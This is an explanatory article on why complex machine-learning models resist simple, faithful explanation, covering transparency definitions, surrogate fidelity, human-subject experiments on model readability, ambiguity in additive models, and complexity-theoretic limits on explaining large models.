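# Why complex machine-learning models are hard to explain simply and faithfully, and what transparent models give up

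## What is a transparent model, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a trained machine-learning model does and why it produces its outputs. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly. Others let a model become as complex as it needs to be to perform well, then produce a separate explanation of it. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years over which approach is better, and much of the argument depends on how a few terms are defined.

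A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's record, and returns an output, such as a prediction that the applicant will repay. A programmer chooses a general form containing numbers called weights or parameters, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the outputs come close to the known answers in a set of past cases. The result is ordinary arithmetic and logic, and anyone who has the numbers can run it.

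A transparent model is one that a person can follow by reading the model itself. Suppose a lender uses the records of past borrowers to train a small decision tree with three yes-or-no questions. If an applicant has missed a payment in the past two years, the output is "approve" only if the loan is smaller than one month's income. If the applicant hasn't, the output is "approve" unless existing debts take more than 40% of income. This tree is transparent because a loan officer can read it, remember all of it, and follow it to a decision.

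The lender also trains a random forest on the same borrowers. The forest has 500 trees with about a thousand questions each, uses forty columns of the record, and outputs the majority vote of its trees. Printed at fifty questions to a page, it would fill 10,000 pages. Even with every page available, nobody at the lender could describe what the forest as a whole does. The forest is a black box, a model whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow even with full access to it.

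Large neural networks are much harder to follow. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone may download (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2026). The model uses only about 104 billion of those weights for any one fragment of text, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At roughly one multiplication per active weight and one multiplication per second, a person would need about 3,300 years to process a single fragment by hand. They would then have a very long list of intermediate numbers, with no explanation of what the numbers represent.

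Researchers at Anthropic have every weight of the company's Claude models, yet the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes the statement that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The interpretability team's long-term aim was to understand the mechanisms of such networks in full, but Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially toward work of nearer-term use to AI safety. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

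Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also counts proprietary formulas as black boxes (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A company can end secrecy by publishing its model, but publishing Kimi K3 did not make it any easier to follow.

### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three meanings of "transparent". One applies to the whole model, one to its parts and one to the algorithm used to train it.

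A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The lender's small tree passes easily, since any applicant meets only two of its three questions. Lipton points out that a model's size can be out of proportion to the work needed for one prediction. The forest, for example, contains half a million questions, but one applicant passes through perhaps a dozen in each tree, or 6,000 in all. At five seconds a question, that takes a little over eight hours. What counts as "reasonable" is a matter of judgment, but eight hours is surely too long for a loan decision. No family of models is guaranteed to pass this test. A linear model with enough features fails, and Lipton allows that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

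Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A credit scorecard, for example, adds and subtracts points, say minus 40 for each missed payment and plus 15 for ten years in the same job. Each line makes sense by itself, even if the card has 2,000 lines and nobody could take in the total. The inputs have to be meaningful too, so a card built on anonymous or heavily processed features would not qualify. Lipton warns against trusting such weights too much, because the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Readable parts also don't make the whole model readable, since each of the forest's half-million questions is as plain as the small tree's three.

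Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. Lipton notes that for a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Two analysts at the lender who fit the same linear model to the same records should therefore get the same weights. Deep learning has no such guarantee. The guarantee is useful, but it does little to help a loan officer understand why the model turned somebody down.

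Later papers use the same three terms with different meanings. A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. Lipton's definitions don't require this, because a decision tree with three questions about anonymous features is simulatable by hand but not decomposable, since its parts have no intuitive meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, uses "algorithmic transparency" for a visible path from input to output, which is a property of the model rather than its training. Calling a model "interpretable" therefore means little until the author says which sense they mean. For judging whether a person can follow a model, simulatability is the strictest of the three and matters most.

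### Explaining a model after training

A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a model, produced after training. Lipton observes that such explanations are attractive because they leave the model unchanged, without reducing its predictive performance. Lipton also remarks that people are interpretable only in this way, if at all. A loan officer can give reasons for a decision without knowing what happened in her brain, and the process that produced the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision.

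Post-hoc explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, or the model's behaviour near one input. Suppose the forest refuses an applicant with a clean record whose debts consume 45% of her income. The lender can rerun the forest on altered copies of her record and find that it would have approved her at 38%. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it may be all she wants. For images, the common local method is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most change the output if altered. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may give a very different map.

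A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list several kinds, among them rankings of how much each feature matters on average. The most ambitious kind is a surrogate model, a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate the outputs of a complex one. The analyst at the lender runs the forest on past applications, sets aside what the borrowers actually did, and trains a new three-question tree to reproduce the forest's decisions. (Surrogates can be local as well. The method LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs around a single case.)

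The lender now has two three-question trees that look alike on paper. The original tree makes the decisions, so its path for one applicant is an exact local explanation, and the printed tree is an exact global one. The surrogate only describes how the forest makes decisions, and that description can be false.

### Fidelity, accuracy and complete faithfulness

To test the claim, the analyst runs both models on the same inputs and counts matches. Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs. For models that output a category, such as approve or refuse, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two outputs agree:

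$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives this definition for a surrogate much like the lender's, a decision tree three levels deep. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) traces the practice to work from 1995. When the outputs are probabilities, researchers often average the squared difference instead, so a lower number means a closer match.

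Accuracy, unlike fidelity, measures how often a model is right about the world. Suppose the analyst checks both models on 1,000 further borrowers whose repayment history the lender knows. The outputs match on 920, so fidelity is 92%. The forest is right about 850 of the borrowers and the surrogate about 830. The 920 matches include 120 borrowers about whom both models are wrong. These rightly count towards fidelity, because a good imitation of the forest includes its mistakes. For this reason, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists that analysts assess fidelity and accuracy separately.

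Burger also measures fidelity over a stated distribution of inputs, because an average can hide a local failure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 borrowers are self-employed, and 60 of the 80 mismatches are among them. Fidelity is then 40% for the self-employed and about 98% for everyone else, but the overall figure of 92% doesn't show this gap. Burger found a milder version of this problem in an experiment with artificial data, in which he fitted local surrogates around 50 points where a small neural network was close to undecided. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhoods but 0.109 close to the points the surrogates were meant to explain.

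An explanation is completely faithful if a person can use it to recover the model's exact output for every possible input. A perfect score on the 1,000 borrowers would not establish that, since the explanation might fail on the next applicant, and forty yes-or-no columns alone allow about a trillion different applicants. The lender's original tree is trivially a completely faithful explanation of itself. It is harder to say whether anything much shorter than the forest could be completely faithful to the forest. In Rudin's view, such an explanation would replace the model.

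### Matching outputs and describing steps

Faithfulness, even when complete, measures only whether an explanation matches the model's outputs. A table listing the forest's decision for every possible applicant would be completely faithful, yet it would contain nothing about trees or votes. The difference between matching outputs and describing how the model produces them is easier to overlook with an ordinary surrogate. Suppose one of the surrogate's three questions is whether the applicant rents her home. The forest has no column for housing, but it uses savings and years at the same address, and renters in the lender's data tend to score low on both. The question therefore helps the surrogate match the forest's outputs, but it gives a false description of how the forest reaches them. An applicant who bought a house because of that description might still be rejected.

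Rudin makes this point with models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate with a rule about race could imitate the outputs fairly well. In her view, the news organisation ProPublica wrongly relied on such a surrogate to analyse COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. It fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race beyond what age and criminal history could account for. Rudin argues that the surrogate could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, though she does not claim to know that it ignores race.

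In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap in language models. They tested how well one language model can stand in for another, so their surrogates were not simple models. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each leaned toward yes. The median squared correlation across pairs of models was 0.72, where 1 would mean that one model's leanings exactly predict the other's after a change of scale. They then deleted sentences one at a time and recorded how far each deletion moved the answer. The median squared correlation for these effects was 0.45, so models that largely agreed on the answer agreed much less about which sentences mattered. Some of the agreement on answers came from both models being right, and on questions that both answered correctly, the effects of deletions correlated more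 closely than the leanings did.

Among the models with open weights, the attention patterns (internal numbers that govern how much the model uses the other words when processing each word) were very similar, but they predicted almost nothing about the effect of deleting a sentence. An account of a model's internal steps therefore needs testing as much as a surrogate does.

### Breiman's conflict and Rudin's denial

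Molnar and colleagues trace readable models to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century, and date the surge of research on explaining black boxes to about 2015. Between those dates, the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped to invent both the standard decision-tree method and the random forest, made the classic statement that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He compared them on ten data sets. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer records, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why, which is more or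 less the programme of post-hoc explanation. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, objected at once that his readable scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 weights, and Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must be traded off, at least for data with meaningful columns, and urges people who make high-stakes decisions to use transparent models instead of explaining black boxes. In a later reply to Breiman, Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that by "simple" he meant only linear models and trees that no computer of his day could optimise. She holds that the conflict disappears where outcomes are noisy, as with loans and re-arrests, but grants that very complex networks now dominate work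 on images and language.

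## How simple must a model be for a person to follow it?

Breiman and Rudin disagree about what people give up by using a readable model, but both assume that people can read one. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people small models and asking them to work out an output, predict the effect of a change, or decide when to overrule the model. Many cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, point out that a single item can be quite large. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are hard to remember until one sees CIA, FBI and NSA in them. It is therefore impossible to deduce from Miller's number how many rules or features a person can handle.

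### Working out an output by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. (A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.) The tree was shown as a diagram, and the other two as worksheets that led participants through every multiplication and addition. Participants had to work out each model's yes-or-no output for one input, then do so again after the researchers changed one value. For the second answer, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet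 for new ones.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, and the neural network's 54% is statistically no better than that. More surprisingly, over a third of participants got the logistic regression's output wrong even with a worksheet, although logistic regression is a standard example of a transparent model.

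Slack and colleagues also counted the operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, that a computer performs to produce each output. In their example tree, a path through five questions takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, so the researchers suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. But they tested no trees or regressions of that size, so the difficulty may come from neural networks themselves rather than the number of operations.

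A correct answer does not prove much understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated classifier and warns that a participant might predict its outputs by associating a highlighted shape with a category, without grasping the rule. Worksheets make this even easier, because someone can fill in every line of a logistic regression correctly without knowing which feature matters most.

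### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues tested what makes a set of rules hard to use. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In six experiments with 150 participants each, they varied the length of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of times a condition reappeared.

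New concepts slowed people most. In the lender's case, the rules might define "overstretched" as having debts above 40% of income or two missed payments, then use that term in later rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each additional line added about one. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full instead of defining it separately, although programmers and lawyers usually define terms separately. The researchers suspect that separate definitions make a rule set harder to scan.

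None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they kept only 367 of the 900 recruits, mostly by excluding people who failed the practice questions. Difficulty would therefore show up mainly as slower answers. Participants did make more mistakes when asked whether a change to the input would alter the answer, which is the kind of question a refused applicant is likely to ask. In five of the six experiments, these questions also took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out an output.

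A model's format also affects how easily people can follow it. An additive model sums one curve per feature, and some versions add heatmaps for pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces an alternative that replaces each heatmap with a few separate curves, such as one for working days and one for days off. In a test with 25 people, participants answered 54% of questions about a bicycle-rental model correctly from the curves and 34% from the version with heatmaps. The gap was wider among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, who scored 65% and 31%. The study is small, and participants all saw the two formats in the same order, so practice or fatigue may account for part of the gap.

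### Does seeing inside a model help people use it?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants to study how people decide what to do with a model's output. They asked participants to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The model used two of the facts for some participants and all eight for others, and only some participants saw its weights. The two-feature model is easy to memorise: $350,000 per bathroom, plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

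In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature model came closest. Those who could see all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

The researchers then asked participants to estimate the prices themselves, to see whether they trusted the model as much as they should. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they would have done best to follow it. People who could see the two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people, for which the researchers divided prices by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. In a third experiment with 1,000 people, they measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the model's,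 and again found no significant difference.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there are. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who could not. The difference disappeared in the third, where participants had estimated every price before they learned that there was a model.

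The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, they warned half the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who could see the weights again did worse than those who couldn't when neither group was warned, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups when both were warned. This fits their explanation, though all four experiments used laypeople and the same simple kind of model.

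Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, argue that a transparent model lets people decide whether to trust it, but does not create trust. The apartment experiments suggest that people often don't take that opportunity when they are busy with something else. But the experimenters saw the model's large weight on bathrooms and knew at once which apartments it would price absurdly, which would have been harder to discover with a black box.

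### Why size is only a proxy

Few people who build models run experiments like these. They usually limit something they can count, such as leaves, terms or rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees at most four questions deep with trees up to twenty deep, and criticizes the deeper ones for giving explanations with well over the five to nine items that some researchers suggest as the limit of human understanding.

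Such limits are sensible, but they don't measure how well a person understands a model. Researchers routinely call decision trees transparent, yet a tree with 500 leaves, the end points that hold its outputs, contains 499 yes-or-no questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind. If such a tree decides loan applications and is evenly balanced, each applicant meets only about nine of those questions, so a loan officer can trace a single decision in under a minute. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever refuses someone for earning more may have to compare hundreds of paths. A lopsided tree with 500 leaves could put one applicant through all 499 questions. Trees with the same number of leaves can therefore be easier or harder to follow, depending on their shape and the reader's task.

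Experiments also suggest that a smaller model is not always easier to follow. In timings by Lage and colleagues, five extra rules added about five seconds to a reader's time, while three new concepts added about eighteen, so a shorter rule set can take longer to work through if it introduces more concepts. The eight-feature apartment model requires only eight multiplications and eight additions or subtractions, but seeing its weights made it harder for people to anticipate. For images, size can be the wrong measure. Rudin, Chen and colleagues regard sparsity as one component of interpretability for tabular data, and ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

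Shorter models are not always more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgments of rules from 390 people in four subject areas. It found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two areas they preferred longer ones. The paper distinguishes comprehensibility, defined by how few mistakes a person makes in applying a model, from plausibility, which is how readily a person accepts the model as an explanation. For example, a model that predicts that every borrower will repay is comprehensible, but few lenders would find it plausible.

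People also differ in what they want to see. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 versions of an additive model of bicycle rentals, with different features, levels of detail and numbers of feature pairs. In an online experiment with 108 people, an algorithm adapted the version to each person in one group. Those people ended up with a variety of versions, but the quality of their insights and their own ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's.

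### When one curve cannot be read by itself

All 92 versions predicted about equally well, although their curves looked different. They belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set, the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best. For additive models this creates a problem that even a very small model can have. With two features, the model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$$

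where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the curves a reader would inspect. The data constrain only their sum. One can raise the first curve by ten points and lower the second by ten without changing any prediction. Researchers deal with this by requiring each curve to average zero over the data, but that does not help when the features are correlated.

Suppose the lender records debts as a percentage of income twice, once from the applicant's form ($x_1$) and once from a credit bureau ($x_2$), and the two figures match in every past record. Suppose also that the score that best fits those records falls by one point for each percentage point of debt. For any function $h$ whatsoever,

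$$\big[-x_1 + h(x_1)\big] + \big[-h(x_2)\big] = -x_1 \quad \text{whenever } x_2 = x_1$$

The first bracket is one possible curve for the form, and the second is the matching curve for the bureau. The table lists four choices of $h$, leaving out constants.

| $h(x)$ | Curve for the form, $f_1$ | Curve for the bureau, $f_2$ | Score if both figures are 40 | Score if the form has 20 and the bureau 50 |
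|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $-x_1$ | $0$ | −40 | −20 |
| $x$ | $0$ | $-x_2$ | −40 | −50 |
| $x/2$ | $-x_1/2$ | $-x_2/2$ | −40 | −35 |
| $3x$ | $2x_1$ | $-3x_2$ | −40 | −110 |

All four models give the same score to every past borrower, so no accuracy test on those records can distinguish them. The curve for the debt declared on the form, $x_1$, falls in two models, stays flat in one and rises in the last. An auditor who saw only the rising curve might conclude that applicants who declare more debt are safer borrowers. That curve describes the model correctly, because raising $x_1$ alone would raise the score. But $x_1$ never changed alone in the data, so the curve is not evidence of how debt affects repayment. The choice between the models matters when someone understates her debts, as the last column shows.

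In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) tested a case like this with additive models made of small neural networks. The outcome was equal to $x_1$, and $x_2$ was an exact copy of $x_1$. The models used both features. When the researchers penalised correlation between the curves, each model relied on one feature, but which one was arbitrary. A moderate penalty did not reduce accuracy. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9 instead, the penalised models were more likely to pick $x_1$, the feature that determined the outcome.

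The general name for this problem is concurvity, where some set of curves, not all zero, sums to zero at every data point. It can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. If $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2$ is its absolute value, their linear correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for $x_1$ reproduces $x_2$ exactly.

An additive model can show a pronounced curve for a feature that has no direct effect on the outcome, if that feature nearly duplicates one that does. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) fitted additive models to artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three features, then replaced one of the three with a closely related feature that had no direct effect. The second model had a pronounced curve for the replacement, but its typical error on new data was only slightly higher, at 0.539 instead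 of 0.528. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so a user would be unlikely to notice the problem from accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues think one stable model may be enough for a user who mainly wants predictable automated decisions. For someone who wants to learn from the curves, they recommend giving experts several models of similar accuracy to compare.

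## Why can no simple explanation match a complex model everywhere?

People in the experiments above struggled with models of only eight weights, so an explanation they can follow has to be short. Whether a short explanation can also be completely faithful to a large model is a mathematical question. Most of the proofs measure an explanation's length in bits, because an explanation precise enough to recover a model's outputs is in effect a computer program, which is a string of zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

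This is a generous standard, because a short program can still be very hard to read. That helps in a proof of impossibility, since if no short program reproduces the model, no short and readable explanation does either.

### Counting the short explanations

Suppose the lender keeps only twenty yes-or-no columns, which allow $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 different applicants. A model for these applicants is a table of 1,048,576 decisions, one bit each, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible models. Short explanations are much scarcer. There are $2^i$ strings of $i$ bits, so the number of programs of at most $k$ bits is at most

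$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} 2^i = 2^{k+1} - 1$$

Suppose $k$ = 10,000, which is about 1,430 characters of plain text, or roughly 250 words. Fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ explanations are that short, so nearly all possible models have no perfect explanation of this length. But a perfect match is a demanding standard, and it is more useful to know how close a short explanation can come.

Let a fair coin settle the model's decision for each of the $N$ = 1,048,576 applicants. An explanation written before the tosses will agree with about half of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent tosses strays from its expected value, gives

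$$\Pr\left(\text{agreement} \ge \tfrac12 + t\right) \le e^{-2Nt^2}$$

An analyst would choose the best explanation after seeing the model, so the calculation has to cover every candidate. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Therefore

$$\Pr\left(\text{some explanation of at most } k \text{ bits has agreement} \ge \tfrac12 + t\right) \le 2^{k+1} e^{-2Nt^2}$$

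For $k$ = 10,000 and $t$ = 0.06, the factor $2^{k+1}$ is about $e^{6932}$ and the other factor is about $e^{-7550}$. Their product is about $e^{-618}$, or less than one in $10^{268}$, so the best 10,000-bit explanation almost certainly matches less than 56% of the decisions. An explanation that used all its bits to list 10,000 decisions, and predicted "approve" for everyone else, would match about 50.5%. By the same inequality, 90% agreement requires at least about 484,000 bits, nearly half the length of the full table.

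In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this argument to show that a random yes-or-no function almost always differs from every short explanation on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states the result for explanations almost as long as the full table, but the proof works only up to about 18% of the table's length, and the result is false for much longer explanations. For example, an explanation that lists 60% of the table and predicts "approve" for the rest gets only about 20% of applicants wrong.

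By this counting argument, almost every possible function lacks a short explanation. But trained models are not a random sample of functions, because training favours regularities in the data, and a function with regularities may well have a short program.

### What a gap in complexity guarantees

Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to any particular model $f$. Write $K(f)$ for its Kolmogorov complexity, and suppose that an explanation $g$ is simpler by more than a constant $c$, which depends only on the programming language:

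$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

Suppose the shortest program for an explanation $g$ is shorter than $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program for the model $f$. Then $f$ and $g$ differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. This is impossible, because no program shorter than $K(f)$ computes $f$.

The theorem guarantees only that a simple explanation and a complex model disagree on at least one input. Suppose we reverse the decision of the lender's small tree for 100 arbitrary applicants, out of the trillion possible with forty yes-or-no columns. Identifying those 100 takes about 3,500 bits, so the altered tree is nearly always far more complex than the original, yet the two still agree on all but 100 of the trillion. If the outputs are probabilities, the disagreement may be only in the tenth decimal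 place.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model can be more complex than its explanation by as much as one likes, while the difference in their performance is as small as one likes. They start with a simple probability distribution over possible outputs and move a tiny amount of probability between two of them, one of which has no short description. Anyone with a program for the altered distribution could find where it differs from the original and so recover that output. The altered distribution must therefore be about as complex as the output. But a short explanation of the original distribution predicts almost as well, because so little probability was moved.

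The theorem also depends on the complexity of the function, which may have little to do with the number of parameters. If the forest's 500 trees were all copies of the small tree, the printout would be long but the function would be simple. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights set only an upper limit on its complexity. Applying the theorem to Kimi K3 would require a lower limit, and no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers can show that a model is simple by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one is little evidence that the model is complex.

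Low complexity doesn't make a model readable. When a network learns a board game purely by playing against itself, the rules of the game, the training code and a random seed determine every weight. A fairly short program can therefore compute the same function by retraining the network and then running it, but nobody would learn how the network plays by reading that program.

### Inputs that never occur

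Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero, where each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. This is true if every possible input has some chance of occurring, though the error may be tiny. Otherwise it can be false.

Some of the trillion possible loan records are contradictory, such as those that combine "no previous loans" with "missed a payment on a previous loan". Suppose the forest follows a simple rule on every consistent record, but its decisions on the contradictory ones have no pattern. The forest is then very complex as a function on all trillion records, but the simple rule has an average error of zero because no real applicant has a contradictory record.

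Rao's proof for this case describes the full model as the simple rule plus corrections for the inputs that never occur. This description is supposed to be shorter than the shortest possible one, which would be a contradiction. But the corrections also take up bits, possibly as many as the simple rule saved.

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, so an explanation of an image classifier could be wrong about nearly all possible inputs and still be right about every photograph.

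### Smooth functions of many inputs

A coin-toss model can treat two nearly identical applicants in opposite ways. Many real models that output a number change more gradually, which might make them easier to explain. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

so moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$.

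Rao gives an upper limit on the length of an explanation for such a function. The explanation scales each of the $d$ inputs from 0 to 1, divides the resulting cube into $m$ equal slices along every side, and records the function's value at the centre of each of the $m^d$ cells. No point is farther than $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most $L\sqrt{d}/(2m)$. With $L = 1$ and a permitted error of 0.1, two inputs need 8 slices per side and 64 recorded values, while ten inputs need 16 slices per side and about 1.1 trillion values. For a permitted error $\delta$, the length in bits is of the order of $(L/\delta)^d \log(L/\delta)$, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

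This shows that a table of that size is enough, but a much shorter explanation might also work. Rao gives a lower bound to rule that out, but the bound grows only in proportion to $d$ and is roughly 33 bits for the ten inputs, ignoring constants. As stated, the bound also can't hold for every Lipschitz function, because a constant function is Lipschitz and has a very short explanation.

*Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) obtains the missing exponential lower limit by a different argument, which counts separate bumps. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) uses the same idea. Cutting the ten-dimensional cube into 4 slices a side makes $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 cells. Suppose the centre of each cell has a cone with a slope of 1 and a height of 0.125, pointing either up or down. Every combination of directions gives a 1-Lipschitz function,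 so there are as many of these functions as there were coin-toss models. An explanation accurate to within 0.1 everywhere would show which way every cone points, so no two functions can share one. By the counting argument, almost all of the functions need explanations of about a million bits. With two inputs, there would be 16 cells, and 16 bits would be enough to record the directions.

Exponential growth is therefore unavoidable for the hardest smooth functions, though a million bits is still far less than a trillion recorded values. *Description Complexity Bounds* also describes its constants as far from tight. Some other kinds of function with many inputs avoid exponential growth. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the variety of functions in a class rather than the number of inputs itself. The usual measure of variety is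 metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) notes that metric entropy grows exponentially with dimension for Lipschitz functions but only linearly for some simpler sets.

If an additive model has ten inputs and none of its ten curves is steeper than 1, a staircase of 50 steps can describe each curve to within 0.01. The total error then stays within 0.1, and the whole explanation takes 500 numbers instead of a trillion.

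Rao also argues that a smooth function needs a much shorter explanation near a single input. This is true for a small enough neighbourhood, because within a distance $\delta/L$ of the input the output changes by at most $\delta$, so one number describes it. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that the length grows only logarithmically, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store a value for each part of the neighbourhood. A neighbourhood wide enough to hold many cones is hard to explain for the same reason as the cube.

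### Models with long outputs

Language models don't usually answer yes or no. Given a prompt $x$, such a model assigns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to every possible text $y$. A completely faithful explanation therefore has to let a fixed interpretation program compute these probabilities to any desired precision. Let $e_x$ be one for a single prompt. Suzuki and Wang prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L_\Lambda |e_x| + 2\log_2\big(L_\Lambda |e_x| + 1\big) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c$$

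The term $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ measures how unlikely the output is under the model, in bits. It is 0 if the model gives $y$ probability 1 and rises by 1 each time the probability halves. Its average over correct outputs is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's performance, and is low for a good model. The explanation has $|e_x|$ characters of at most $L_\Lambda$ bits each (7 for ASCII), so its length is at most $L_\Lambda |e_x|$ bits. The second logarithm is a small overhead. On the right, $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, and $c$ is the same constant for every model, prompt and output.

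Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma. If a task demands complex outputs and a model performs well on it, no explanation of the model can be both completely faithful and readable. They measure readability by length, since people can't read or remember very long texts. Some long explanations, such as "01" repeated a million times, are easy to follow, but they aren't counterexamples because a one-line program can replace them.

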